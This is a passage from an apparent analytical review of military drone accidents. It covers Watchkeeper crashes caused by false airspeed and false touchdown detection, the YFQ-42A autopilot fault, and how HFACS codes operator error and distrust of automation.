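At 10:39 the crew received the first caution that the airspeed readings disagreed. It cleared after 14 seconds. At 8,800 feet the wind reached the permitted limit of 45 knots, and the crew began to descend. From 10:56 the cautions kept returning. By 11:05 the aircraft was pitching up and down about every 27 seconds, gaining and losing around 200 feet each time.

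The panel worked out how the software and the plugged tubes could keep this going:

1. The computer receives an airspeed that is too high, so it reduces power and raises the nose to slow down.
2. The aircraft climbs. Static pressure falls and the false airspeed goes up further, so the computer keeps trying to slow an aircraft that is already slow.
3. The plug shifts or the computer discards the bad reading, and the airspeed figure suddenly drops.
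4. The computer adds power and lowers the nose. The aircraft descends and speeds up, the plug forms again, and the cycle restarts.

Each of these responses, like the software's protective manoeuvres, would have been reasonable if the measured airspeed had been correct. When the measured airspeed falls to within one metre per second of a stall, the software opens the throttle fully, levels the nose and ignores the operator's commands until the danger has passed. It made interventions of this kind more than 30 times in ten minutes. Some were unnecessary, and at other times the aircraft was close to stalling but the protection did not start because the measured airspeed was safely above the threshold.

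The crew could do little except send a series of "fly to coordinate" commands and keep the aircraft over the sea, which the panel considered the safest choice. They could not get it to descend further. At 11:15 its real speed fell below the stalling speed, while the false reading stayed well above it. The aircraft rolled right, then banked left past 70 degrees, against a normal limit of 25, and fell into Cardigan Bay.

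The recorded airspeed rose while the nose was high and the engine was slowing, which is physically impossible. The flight computer was never found, so investigators calculated the real airspeed by taking the aircraft's movement over the ground from its satellite position and subtracting the wind, which they estimated from weather radar. Their calculation showed that the airspeed swung between values above the aircraft's 85-knot maximum and values too low to fly.

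Engineers from the companies that designed Watchkeeper first suggested that a gust might have damaged the tail, because the aircraft's data showed the wind changing direction and rising from 37 to 53 knots in 27 seconds. But the onboard computer calculates wind from airspeed, so a false airspeed reading produces a false wind reading, and the Met Office found the supposed gust implausible. The panel still thought it highly likely that the left tail surface had stuck or been damaged about two minutes before the flight ended, perhaps during one of the violent manoeuvres caused by the false airspeed reading. It could not rule out that this contributed to the final loss of control.

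### Whether the Watchkeeper software was sound

WK042 belongs mostly with the false-data cases, but its software was also partly at fault. The computer could substitute an estimate when readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air failed, but it could not do the same for airspeed. It calculated a reference airspeed only to check the sensors, and it kept using their readings even after it had rejected all of them.

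There had been a warning in July 2012, when another Watchkeeper repeatedly levelled off during its climb. The panel re-examined the data and found that one probe had a moving blockage, very probably water. The other probe worked properly, but the computer did not reject the bad readings, which skewed the average. Engineers later changed the rules for rejecting readings, but the panel found that the design companies' British staff did not always understand the algorithms, so nobody could say how well these would protect the aircraft.

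The panel concluded that the 2017 crash most likely resulted from a stall caused by the false airspeed the flight software was using. It listed the long time in cloud and rain, the blocked probes and the software's rules for handling sensor readings as contributing factors. This describes the crash well but doesn't fit any of the usual categories. Under Nullmeyer and colleagues' three groups (equipment, maintenance and operations), it would be an equipment failure. The Army sorts mishaps into materiel, environmental and human, and an Army analyst could argue for either of the first two. "Mechanical" is also misleading, since a blocked probe isn't broken and works again once it dries out.

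Whether a crash counts as equipment failure or human error can also depend on why the computer lacked correct data. Koch describes an Army drone that flew into the ground under control because nobody had loaded the terrain-height data into its control station, and lists the crash as human error. WK042's computer also lacked a correct figure that it needed, but the cause was a wet tube, so that crash counts as an equipment failure.

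### A computer that switched halves

The following month, in March 2017, the Watchkeeper WK043 crashed into the same bay. The crew's screens showed a cascade of warnings as the flight computer switched from one of its two halves to the other.

Switching from one half of a redundant system to the other is supposed to be the safe response to a fault, but it can go wrong in three ways. One half may really have broken. A false fault signal may have triggered an unnecessary switch. Or the half that took over may have had faulty logic or incorrect information about what the aircraft was doing. If both halves run the same faulty logic, switching does not help.

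These possibilities can look much the same from the control station, because the crew see the warnings and the aircraft's movements but not the calculations between them. The detailed record of those calculations is in the flight computer, and the panel did not have WK043's flight computer. An analyst who had only the warnings would probably code this kind of loss as equipment failure. That would be right in that the crew did not cause the fault, but an engineer could not tell from the label whether to replace a circuit board or rewrite the software.

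### Software errors that went down as human factors

Accidents caused by software errors can also be classified under human factors. In December 1999 a Global Hawk landed at an alternate airfield because of a temperature problem, and the crew told it to taxi, unaware that a bug in the mission-planning software had set the taxi speed at that point to 155 knots. The aircraft accelerated, could not make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Williams classed the accident under human factors because the planning process was so complicated, with one mission plan taking three to five weeks to write and validate. A reviewer with better tools might have noticed the wrong speed, but the error came from the software.

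In another accident in the same study, a Shadow crash-landed after its automatic landing system failed, and the crew sent it a command to stop its engine. The aircraft's damaged antenna never received the command, so the ground software received no acknowledgement and kept the command active. When the same control station took over a second Shadow on its approach to land, the software sent the command to that aircraft, which stopped its engine and crashed. Williams recorded a procedural error, because the crew had skipped checklist items, and a display problem, because nothing clearly showed that the command was still active. Both classifications are fair, but neither mentions that the software sent one aircraft's command to another.

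The Navy had a more straightforward failure in August 2010, when a later model of Fire Scout lost its link during a test flight from southern Maryland. Because of what the Navy called a software fault, the aircraft did not turn for home as it should have, and it flew into the restricted airspace around Washington, D.C., before operators regained control and landed it safely.

This failure was a software fault, not a mechanical one or an operator's mistake. Because the helicopter returned undamaged, a record of damage and injury would omit it. If the helicopter had hit a hillside, the same fault would have caused a Class A mishap. Accident totals are therefore a poor measure of how often automation fails, and the near misses they omit are among the reasons operators come to distrust it.

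### The YFQ-42A and its miscalculated weight

The clearest recent loss to an automation failure was the crash of a YFQ-42A, one of the two Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes, on 6 April 2026. It crashed shortly after take-off near an airport in the California desert owned by its manufacturer, General Atomics. Nobody was hurt. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". After reviewing the accident with the Air Force, the company changed the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

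Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, gives the fullest account, based on an interview with the company's president, David Alexander. General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, but the company had tuned it for aircraft like the Reaper that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed an autopilot closer to a fighter's, able to turn the aircraft sharply without overstressing the airframe. The company designed a new one, which had made about 43 flights by June.

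Trimble describes it as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. This kind of controller starts from the motion it wants and works backwards, through a mathematical model of the aircraft, to the control movements that should produce it. The model has to include weight and balance. Lift tends to rotate the aircraft around its centre of gravity, and the strength of that effect is:

turning moment = lift × distance from the centre of gravity to the point where the lift acts

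General Atomics has not published the size of its error, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a small jet's wings produce 30,000 newtons of lift and the model places the centre of gravity 5 centimetres from its true position. The autopilot's calculation of the pitching moment is then off by 1,500 newton-metres. If the aircraft's resistance to pitching (its moment of inertia) is 10,000 kilogram square metres, the error changes the pitch rate by about 9 degrees per second every second. After one second the nose is more than 4 degrees from where it should be. Feedback from motion sensors would normally correct much of this, but an aircraft that has just left the runway has very little height in which to recover.

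Neither the company's statement nor Alexander's interview explains where the wrong values came from. A person could have entered the wrong fuel load or equipment weight before the flight, a fuel sensor could have been faulty, or the software could have applied the wrong formula to the right inputs. The word "miscalculation" and the software fix both suggest a wrong formula. This evidence is not conclusive, because engineers can also change software to make it reject bad inputs, which is roughly what happened with Watchkeeper after 2012. Alexander's summary was that "there was an issue with it" and that the company had fixed it.

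No published explanation of this crash includes an operator override, so "human" would be an odd code for it unless it referred to the designers. "Mechanical" would be worse, since no account mentions a broken part. Under the Army's scheme, the crash would most likely be coded "materiel" because no other category fits better.

The reported fault in the YFQ-42A crash was in the autopilot, so calling it an AI failure would also be wrong, or at least too vague. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the aircraft has two separate layers of software. Flight software, which includes the autopilot, keeps it in the air. Mission software, the "AI pilot", decides on manoeuvres from an operator's general directions and passes them to the flight software. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During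 Test in California* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, describes the crash as a malfunction of the AI system. Someone who came to distrust the mission software because of that entry would be drawing the wrong lesson.

An operator who moves from a Reaper, whose autopilot has millions of hours of evidence behind it, to a YFQ-42A has almost no evidence for deciding how far to trust the repaired autopilot. One crash in 43 flights gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 8 for the risk of a crash per flight. The software has since changed, so even that wide range is out of date.

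## Operator error and how it is coded

When investigators decide that people contributed to a crash, they have to record who did what and why, because "operator error" alone is too vague to help an air force choose between retraining its pilots, redesigning their consoles and changing how it supervises them. The American services use a common coding scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which their safety centres agreed to adopt in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data* (2005). Before then, the services used many different models, which made it hard to compare their data or plan joint remedies.

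### The four levels

HFACS grew out of James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of cheese, with holes where a defence has failed or never existed. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, the operator's last actions or omissions before the crash. Others are latent failures, such as a bad training course, which may go unnoticed for years. The current edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), has about 100 detailed codes in four levels.

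Unsafe acts are the operator's actions or omissions that led directly to the mishap. They can be errors, which are unintended, or "known deviations", which deliberately depart from the rules. *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Manning, Rash and colleagues, 2004) describes a Predator crash in March 2001 in which the pilot met icing and lost control. The accident report faulted the pilot for not immediately carrying out the checklist for a failed airspeed and altitude system, an omission that counts as an unsafe act.

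Preconditions are the circumstances that made the act more likely, including the operator's state of mind, the equipment, the weather and how the crew worked together. When another Predator iced up and lost engine power over Bosnia in April 1999, the accident report found that the two pilots had focused too much on the weather and not communicated well. The HFACS codes for these problems are "fixation" and "ineffective team resource management".

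Supervision covers everyone in charge of the crew, from the immediate supervisor to the squadron commander. If a Reaper pilot who has not landed the aircraft in six months crashes on landing, the coder can cite the commander for scheduling someone who was out of practice.

Organisational influences come from higher headquarters, purchasing offices and training schools. For the Global Hawk that tried to taxi at 155 knots, a coder could cite the organisation for providing poorly designed planning tools.

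### From a report to a set of codes

The U.S. Department of Defense wants coders to reconstruct the sequence of events, ask why each abnormal event occurred, and work out how the causes affected one another before they turn to the list of codes. They then choose codes and must write a statement of the evidence for each one. If they have trouble writing it, the code probably doesn't apply.

Some coding rules affect the totals that researchers later analyse. Coders must assign at least one precondition to every unsafe act, so finding a precondition behind every act may show only that they followed the rules. A coder who blames equipment design must also look for an organisational failure behind it. Coders can assign any number of codes, so a diligent coder will produce a longer list than a hurried one.

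The amount of detail recorded has also depended on the cost of the accident. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Version 7.0* required investigators to choose detailed codes for Class A and B mishaps, but only to answer a series of yes-or-no questions for Class C and D. Records of cheaper accidents from that period may therefore show that an operator's state of mind mattered but not what it was.

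### The Predator B lost near Nogales

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, or Reaper, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the Mexican border at night. Because it belonged to U.S. Customs and Border Protection rather than the military, the civilian National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The pilot worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics.

The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, and the pilot could fly from either. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what the console was controlling:

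| Lever position | When flying the aircraft | When running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, stopping the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades to reduce drag | Narrows the iris |

Werfelman (2007), in *Reining in the UAs*, gives the sequence from the official report. Soon after 3 a.m. the pilot's console locked up. The pilot decided to fly from the other console and told the camera operator, a border agent, that they needed to swap. The agent left the control station. The checklist required a pilot at each console during the change and the levers on both to match. The pilot was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and left the second console's lever in the middle, where camera operators usually kept it. When that console took control of the aircraft, the lever position that had locked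 the camera's iris cut off the fuel.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. *The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Johnson and Shea, 2008) reports that the second console's displays were still set up for camera work and did not show engine data, and that no distinctive alarm sounded for a stopped engine. The pilot switched off the ground transmitter, expecting the aircraft to start its lost-link procedure and climb, but without an engine it could only descend. The aircraft also shut down its satellite link to save its battery, which disabled the automatic ignition that might have restarted the engine. An instructor was supposed to be in the room but was in a hangar across the ramp. By the time the instructor arrived and saw that the controls were wrongly set, the aircraft was too low for the ground antenna to reach it.

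The safety board gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence. It listed the repeated console lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the border agency's weak oversight as contributing factors.

Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, sorted the same evidence into the four HFACS levels. They used broad categories, but a coder working with version 8.0 could record the main points like this:

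| Level | What happened | A code that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The pilot changed consoles without the checklist | Procedure or checklist not followed correctly |
| Precondition | One lever worked either the iris or the fuel valve | Controls and/or switches |
| Precondition | Losing the engine also disabled its automatic restart | Automated system created a hazardous condition |
| Precondition | The pilot had 27 hours on this type and 519 on the older Predator, whose levers needed no matching | Lack of proficiency/experience |
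| Supervision | The instructor was out of the room | Ineffective supervisory or command oversight |
| Supervision | An official still in training let the pilot fly with 5 of 32 training events unfinished | Failure to enforce published rules/guidance |
| Organisation | The consoles kept locking up and the agency had few spare parts | Inadequate program management/governance |

Several of these choices are debatable. If the pilot knew that the checklist applied and deliberately skipped it, the act was a known deviation, not an error. The pilot's experience on the older Predator could equally be coded as "negative habit transfer", the carrying over of a habit from one system to another where it is wrong. Carrigan and colleagues list the failure to raise the altitude of the lost-link route as a precondition, but another coder could call it an unsafe act because it was the pilot's own omission.

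They argue that HFACS revealed causes the safety board had missed. They single out complacency in several organisations and the lack of a reliability analysis, which could have exposed the flaw in the automatic restart before anyone flew the aircraft. They also list the absence of a simulator where pilots could practise emergencies. This is a little unfair to the board, because its 22 recommendations went well beyond its list of causes. According to Werfelman, the board wanted the border agency to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, provide clear warnings, find a way to restart an engine during a lost link, review its stock of spare parts and train pilots better for emergencies.

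The board had therefore recognised many of the same problems. But researchers who compile statistics usually count causes rather than recommendations, so a table of probable causes would attribute the Nogales crash to a pilot who skipped a checklist and an instructor who was absent.

Johnson and Shea used a different method to chart the crash, linking events to the conditions behind them. They add that the border agency both ran the flights and regulated them, because the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated the regulation to it. The four military HFACS levels have no obvious place for an outside regulator.

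Distrust of automation played no apparent part in the Nogales crash. If anything, the pilot relied too much on the lost-link procedure, which could not make the aircraft climb without engine power.

### What the main studies counted

In the broadest of the early HFACS studies, Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues at the U.S. Air Force reassessed 221 drone mishaps from 1994 to 2003 across all four American services and found human factors in 133 (60.2 per cent). They analysed the services separately because the crews and aircraft differed so much. The Air Force had trained pilots flying large aircraft, while the other services mostly had enlisted operators flying smaller, cheaper ones.

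According to Adams's (2005) report on the study, a higher proportion of Air Force mishaps came from skill-based errors, mostly mistakes in procedure. Air Force pilots also made as many errors of judgment as enlisted operators who had never flown. The two groups operated different aircraft, so the comparison does not prove that flying experience is useless. Mishaps involving poor crew coordination were about equally frequent in every service.

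Manning and colleagues coded the Army's drone accidents from fiscal 1995 to 2003 with both a version of HFACS and the Army's own scheme, which sorts human causes into failures of the individual, the leader, training, support and standards. Of the 18 accidents that involved human error, 11 (about 61 per cent) included an unsafe act or failure by an individual, which was the most common category under both schemes.

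The agreement between the schemes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same team applied both to the same reports. A coder who misunderstood an accident would probably misclassify it under both schemes. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their coding was "somewhat subjective" and that some reports were incomplete.

Taranto (2013), in *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, compared the Predator with the Reaper, which flies differently but uses the same ground control station, to see whether crews' errors depended on the aircraft or the station. Among 88 human-error mishaps from 2006 to 2011, there was no statistically significant difference between the aircraft in the kinds of error, and Taranto concluded that standards for human performance should be tied to the station. With only 88 mishaps, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.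 It also left out mishaps without human error, so it cannot show what share of all mishaps involved human error.

Taranto also tested how well coders agreed. An aerospace medicine specialist and an aerospace physiologist recoded a sample of the mishaps, and Taranto compared their codes with the original investigators' using a statistic called kappa, which allows for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

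Suppose two coders each cite supervision in 20 of 100 mishaps. If they picked those 20 at random, they would still agree on about 68 mishaps, with both citing it in 4 and neither citing it in 64. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Taranto's coders reached "moderate to good" agreement, which is enough to identify broad patterns, but coders could easily disagree about a single crash.

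In *An Analysis of Human Causal Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Accidents* (2014), Oncu and Yildiz, two Turkish officers at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, examined 68 accidents and classed 65 per cent of the 287 causal factors as human. They also coded three accidents themselves as case studies and compared the results. They concluded that the coder's perception affects which codes an accident receives, so the coding itself can contain human error.

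Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Over a decade of UAV incidents*, collected reports from nine investigation organisations on 77 accidents to medium and large drones over 12 years, and judged that 42 (55 per cent) involved a human factor. They added an external level to the usual four, which could cover a regulator like the one at Nogales. Many of the accidents included decision errors, which tended to occur alongside problems in the operator's mental state or in the "technological environment", meaning displays, controls and automation. This suggests that confusing equipment contributes to some bad decisions, but an association between such broad categories cannot show whether operators trusted the automation too much or too little.

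### Why the human share runs from 17 to 80 per cent

A 2003 Defense Department reliability study put human error in only 17 per cent of drone mishaps, and Adams cites other estimates of 34 to 51 per cent. At the other extreme, the Predator study that found a shift from mechanical to human causes attributed 80 per cent of its later mishaps to operators. The figures measure different things:

| Study | What the percentage describes | Figure |
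|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 2003 | Drone mishaps involving human error | 17% |
| Grindley and colleagues | Accidents to medium and large drones with a human factor | 55% |
| Tvaryanas and colleagues | Mishaps in four services with a human factor | 60.2% |
| Manning and colleagues | Human-error accidents with an individual's unsafe act | 61% |
| Oncu and Yildiz | Causal factors classed as human | 65% |
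| Predator shift study | Last 15 Class A mishaps, attributed to operators | 80% |

The 60.2 per cent is a share of all mishaps, while the 61 per cent is a share of accidents that involved human error, so the two figures do not confirm each other.

The rule for coding accidents with several causes can produce most of this range by itself. In two of ten invented crashes, the operator made a mistake and nothing broke. In three, a part broke and the operator then mishandled the emergency. In another three, a mechanic's mistake made a part fail. In the last two, a part failed and nobody was at fault.

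Analysts can read the same crash reports correctly and still reach different figures for human error, depending on how they code the causes. If an analyst allows one cause per crash and gives priority to any broken part, human error accounts for 20 per cent of the crashes. Counting every crash with an operator error raises the share to 50 per cent, and including mechanics' errors raises it to 80 per cent. If the analyst counts individual factors instead, there are eight human errors and eight broken parts, so half the factors are human.

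The share of accidents attributed to human error also depends on the fleet and period studied. Pilots have more chances to make a mistake when they land an aircraft by hand than when it lands itself. The human share also rises when equipment becomes more reliable, as happened with the Predator. Early percentages can rest on very few accidents. Williams had only 24 for the Shadow, whereas *A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents* (Kelley, Curry and Feltman, 2020) covered 288 Army accidents from 2010 to 2015 alone.

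A study's damage threshold can raise or lower the share of mishaps attributed to human error. Tvaryanas and colleagues included mishaps that cost as little as $20,000, whereas the Predator shift study counted only Class A mishaps. If clumsy landings usually bend the landing gear and engine failures usually destroy the aircraft, human error will account for a smaller share in a study limited to expensive accidents. The share will be larger if crew errors tend to destroy aircraft and crews tend to save aircraft that develop minor faults.

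An even higher figure, 80 to 90 per cent, appears in the introductions to several military documents, but it describes aviation or military mishaps in general and does not come from a count of drone crashes. The U.S. Department of Defense stated in 2005 that human error was a cause of 80 to 90 per cent of mishaps and was present without being a cause in "another 50 to 60 percent". Those groups add up to at least 130 per cent of mishaps, so the statement cannot be right as written.

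### The codes for automation, and the missing code for distrust

The current version of HFACS has no code for overriding automation that was working, so none of these percentages measures how often operators did this.

The main automation code is PE205, "Automated System Created a Hazardous Condition". Version 7.0 had a nearly identical code called "Automated System Creates an Unsafe Situation". PE205 applies when the design, function, reliability, logic or another aspect of an automated system harmed the operator's performance. This definition could cover an autopilot that dives for no reason, one that works but has a confusing display, and perhaps one whose past failures have made crews wary. Counting PE205 codes therefore doesn't show how often the automation was wrong.

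Too much trust in the equipment is easier to record than too little. The definition of "inattention" (PC101) includes over-reliance on automation as a possible reason, and "overconfidence" (PC206) includes overestimating what the aircraft or equipment can do. No equivalent code covers an operator who underestimates the equipment.

Some other codes come close to describing the override of distrusted automation. Coders can use PE202, for instruments and warnings, when operators have heard so many alarms that they stop responding. That can be a form of distrust, but these operators are ignoring the automation rather than acting against it. "Ignored a caution/warning" (AE205) applies when an operator understands a warning but turns to something that seems more urgent, so it does not cover an operator who thinks the warning is false.

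The closest single code is probably "change blindness/inaccurate expectation" (PC110), which applies when an operator's expectations led them to misinterpret what they saw. An operator who expects the autopilot to fail may mistake a normal manoeuvre for the start of that failure. The same code could apply to an operator who overlooks a real failure because they expect the autopilot to work, since it doesn't record which way the expectation was wrong.

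Only one code, OC003, explicitly mentions too little confidence in equipment. It covers "organizational over- or under-confidence" in aircraft and other systems, so it would apply if an air force's leaders taught every crew to switch off a reliable landing system, but not if a single pilot distrusted that system while everyone else trusted it. Because the code combines overconfidence and underconfidence, counting its uses would not show which was more common.

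In a hypothetical crash, a drone on a normal automatic approach lowers its nose to correct for a gust. The operator, who has heard stories about the autopilot diving into the ground, takes manual control, pulls up too hard and stalls the aircraft. One coder might choose "over-controlled aircraft" and "lack of proficiency/experience". Another might choose a poor real-time assessment of risk and an inaccurate expectation, and add PE205 because the screen did not show why the nose had dropped. Both sets of codes are reasonable, but neither would let a later researcher identify the crash as a case of distrust.

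Coders may also have good reason to leave distrust out. The U.S. Department of Defense advises them to drop contentious codes and favour ones that support corrective action, and an operator's opinion of an autopilot is hard to prove. If distrust is recorded, it is most likely to be in the written statement that justifies a code or in the crew's account of the flight. A search of the codes alone would miss any individual cases of distrust.

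## Three Watchkeeper crashes in which crews overrode the automation

Accident codes cannot show whether a crew overrode working automation, so the evidence must come from individual inquiries. The British Army's Watchkeeper provides three cases. In October 2014 and November 2015, crews switched off the safeguards that abort a bad landing, and the aircraft (WK031 and WK006) dived into the runway from a few metres up. In June 2018, WK050 had aborted its own landing and was climbing away when the pilot stopped its engine. Whether distrust explains any of these overrides depends partly on what the automation was doing at the time, which differed considerably between the crashes.

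### How Watchkeeper detects the ground

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes in detail how the aircraft lands. Two units that combine satellite navigation with motion sensors supply its position. The radar and beacon beside the runway refine that position, but the aircraft can land without them. It gets its height from air pressure, satellite navigation, the ground radar and a pair of laser altimeters under the fuselage. The lasers are used for the last few metres because the runway may be slightly higher or lower than the figure stored in the computer.

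A normal landing goes like this:

1. At the connect point, the last waypoint before the landing, the computer lowers the flaps, slows the aircraft from 65 knots to about 55 and switches on the lasers. It also steers the aircraft onto a glide slope of 3 degrees.
2. From at least 1,200 metres before touchdown, it gives priority to staying on that slope.
3. At the underrun point, between 500 and 2,000 metres before touchdown, it uses the lasers to correct its height figure.
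4. At 7 metres it halves the angle of descent, a manoeuvre called the semi-flare, and lines the nose up with the runway.
5. At 1 metre it starts checking for touchdown.
6. After touchdown it moves the tail surfaces to push the nose down, which presses the nosewheel onto the runway so that it can steer. The engine idles and the hook catches the cable.

Pushing the nose down is harmless when the wheels are on the ground. A few metres up, it puts the aircraft into a dive.

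Watchkeeper's software infers a landing from the aircraft's movements. Thales chose this over a switch in the landing gear because some of the main-wheel switches on Watchkeeper's predecessor, the Hermes 450, had failed, and the Army wanted Watchkeeper to use rough strips, which could break more of them. Watchkeeper does have a switch on its nose gear, but the landing software does not use it. That switch only keeps the radar and the high-powered laser from operating on the ground.

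The software checks for touchdown only during a "ground touch window", which normally opens when the lasers read less than 1 metre for a tenth of a second. It then calculates what amounts to a score:

touch score = vertical jolt − pitch rate

A score above 7 for a tenth of a second counts as a touchdown. The jolt, in metres per second squared, is positive when the aircraft's apparent weight is greater than in level flight and negative when it is less. The pitch rate, in degrees per second, is negative when the nose is dropping.

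In a firm landing, the wheels might produce a jolt of 4 while the nose drops at 5 degrees per second, for a score of 4 − (−5) = 9. But an aircraft whose nose drops sharply in mid-air can get the same score, for example with a jolt of −3 and a pitch rate of −12, since −3 − (−12) = 9. The window is meant to prevent this confusion by keeping the test off until the aircraft is almost on the runway.

After the first touchdown, the software tests for a bounce, labelled an "air jump". A bounce begins when the aircraft's apparent weight falls slightly below its level-flight value and ends when it rises again. The status then changes to "on ground" and stays there unless the computer or the crew aborts the landing, which resets it to "in air".

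### Automatic aborts and the master override

The Defence Safety Authority panel lists 20 conditions that make the computer abort a landing. They include drifting off the glide slope, losing contact with the ground station, and getting conflicting readings from the two lasers. After an abort, the aircraft climbs to a set point, the control station displays a reason, and the crew can try again.

Crews can switch off 12 of the 20 individually before the approach. A known fault had swapped two of the overrides, so to suppress a false warning that the aircraft was too close to the ground, a crew had to select "altitude deviation" instead of "ground proximity".

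The other eight conditions have no override of their own. One is a timer that starts when the ground touch window opens. If the aircraft has not settled into its landing roll within 2.8 seconds, the computer aborts. The timer is a sensible check on the touchdown software, because an aircraft that has really landed should be rolling by then.

The master override cancels all 20 automatic aborts, including those eight, so only the crew's own abort command still works. In a presentation in March 2015, five months after the first crash, Thales recommended using the override when going around again would put people at greater risk.

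The master override can also change when the touchdown test begins. If the lasers fail or disagree late in the approach, the computer stops using them and starts the test at 20 metres instead of 1, because satellite height can be several metres out. If the aircraft were on the runway but its satellite height read 5 metres, a test set to start at 1 metre would never begin. However, starting at 20 metres means the software may be checking for a landing while the aircraft is still in the air, where gusts can shake it.

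### WK031: a gust over a wet runway

WK031 took off from West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. Its crew were civilians from UAV Tactical Systems, a joint venture that makes Watchkeeper, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. FlightGlobal, quoting the inquiry, reports that the flight was for training and to keep crew members in practice. Thunderstorms were forecast, and the aircraft came back after 90 minutes.

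The crew worried that the lasers would misread over a wet runway. They knew the computer would abort if it found a height discrepancy, so they selected the override for altimeter differences. They also selected the master override. The lasers did give false readings during the approach.

With the master override on and the lasers unreliable, the 20-metre window meant that the software was checking for touchdown while the aircraft was still well above the runway. A gust moved the aircraft enough for the software to register a touchdown. At 10 to 15 feet, the computer began its after-landing routine and pushed the nose down.

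The crew did not see this happen. The landing system indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, and they learned of the crash when someone reported it on the control tower's radio frequency. They tried to cut the engine, but they had already lost the data link.

The inquiry concluded that the computer had wrongly registered a touchdown in turbulent air. Without either override, the aircraft would probably have aborted the landing when the lasers gave inconsistent heights, and the crew would have had to try again with a storm approaching. Another attempt would also have been risky, so the decision to force a landing is easier to defend here than in the next crash.

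The crew could also have chosen the less drastic altimeter override instead of the master override. Under the software specification quoted in the later WK006 inquiry, the window opens at 20 metres only if the master override is on. With just the altimeter override, it should have stayed closed until a laser reading fell below 1 metre. The gust might then have done no harm, although a badly wrong laser reading could still have opened the window early.

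### A warning that led to no software change

In February 2015 the military authorities issued safety advice about the landing software, based on the WK031 inquiry's early work. The Army resumed Watchkeeper flights on 18 March with the same landing logic.

The final part of the Defence Safety Authority's WK006 report (2016) describes what happened to the advice. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft treated the fault as a limit on what Watchkeeper could do rather than a safety problem. The team reasoned that an aircraft with this fault would probably crash on the runway, where it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and that the same weather was unlikely to recur. Thales suggested several changes, including altering the touchdown test when the master override was on and adding a physical switch to the wheels. The work then stalled because the team was waiting for the WK031 inquiry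 to report and Thales was waiting for instructions from the team.

The ministry published the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* on 12 August 2016, nine months after WK006 crashed for much the same reason as WK031.

The team's reasoning about injury held up in the second crash, which happened on a runway and hurt nobody. But the team mistakenly treated the weather as the hazard. A gust had triggered the false touchdown in 2014, but any sharp drop of the nose during the touchdown-detection window could do the same.

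### WK006: a touchdown at 325 feet

On 2 November 2015 an Army crew flew WK006 from Boscombe Down, an airfield in Wiltshire. The captain was an instructor with 92 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper. The pilot and the payload operator had finished their conversion course in mid-October, each had fewer than 50 hours on the aircraft, and they were making their first flight since the course. Fog limited visibility at take-off to 150 metres. The captain and the officer who authorised the flight saw the weather as a chance to show the two graduates how the system performed in poor conditions and help them gain confidence in it.

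The flight itself went well, apart from the failure of two air-temperature sensors. When the crew returned in mid-afternoon, the cloud base was still below 100 feet and the runway radar system was not working, so the aircraft had to land by satellite navigation.

The crew selected the "altitude deviation" override, as the reference cards instructed for low cloud. At 15:38 the aircraft reached the connect point and the lasers came on. Their light reflected off the cloud just below, giving readings of 0.53 and 0.85 metres. The aircraft was more than 300 feet up, but these readings opened the 2.8-second ground touch window. No touchdown registered before the window closed, so the computer aborted the landing.

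The crew saw the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" and sent the landing command again to make sure the aircraft had received it. The aircraft turned towards the start of the landing route instead, so they aborted the landing manually and it flew to the go-around point.

On the second approach, four minutes later, cloud opened the window again, and this time the software registered a touchdown and a bounce. "Air Jump" appeared briefly on the crew's display. Then the timer expired and the computer aborted the approach, which reset the status to "in air". The automation had made a serious error about where the ground was, and one of its safeguards corrected it within two seconds.

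The captain discussed the problem with the authorising officer, a civilian contractor who had come into the control station but did not put on a headset. Less than three minutes after the second abort, the crew selected the master override. The computer's log of the third approach shows what that did:

| Time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 362 ft | Connect point. The lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the window opens |
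| 15:49:47.2 | | Software registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
| 15:49:48.8 | | Timer expires. Master override blocks the abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 325 ft | Software registers the end of the bounce. Status becomes "on ground" |
| 15:50:25.5 | 136 ft | Lasers disagree. Master override blocks another abort |
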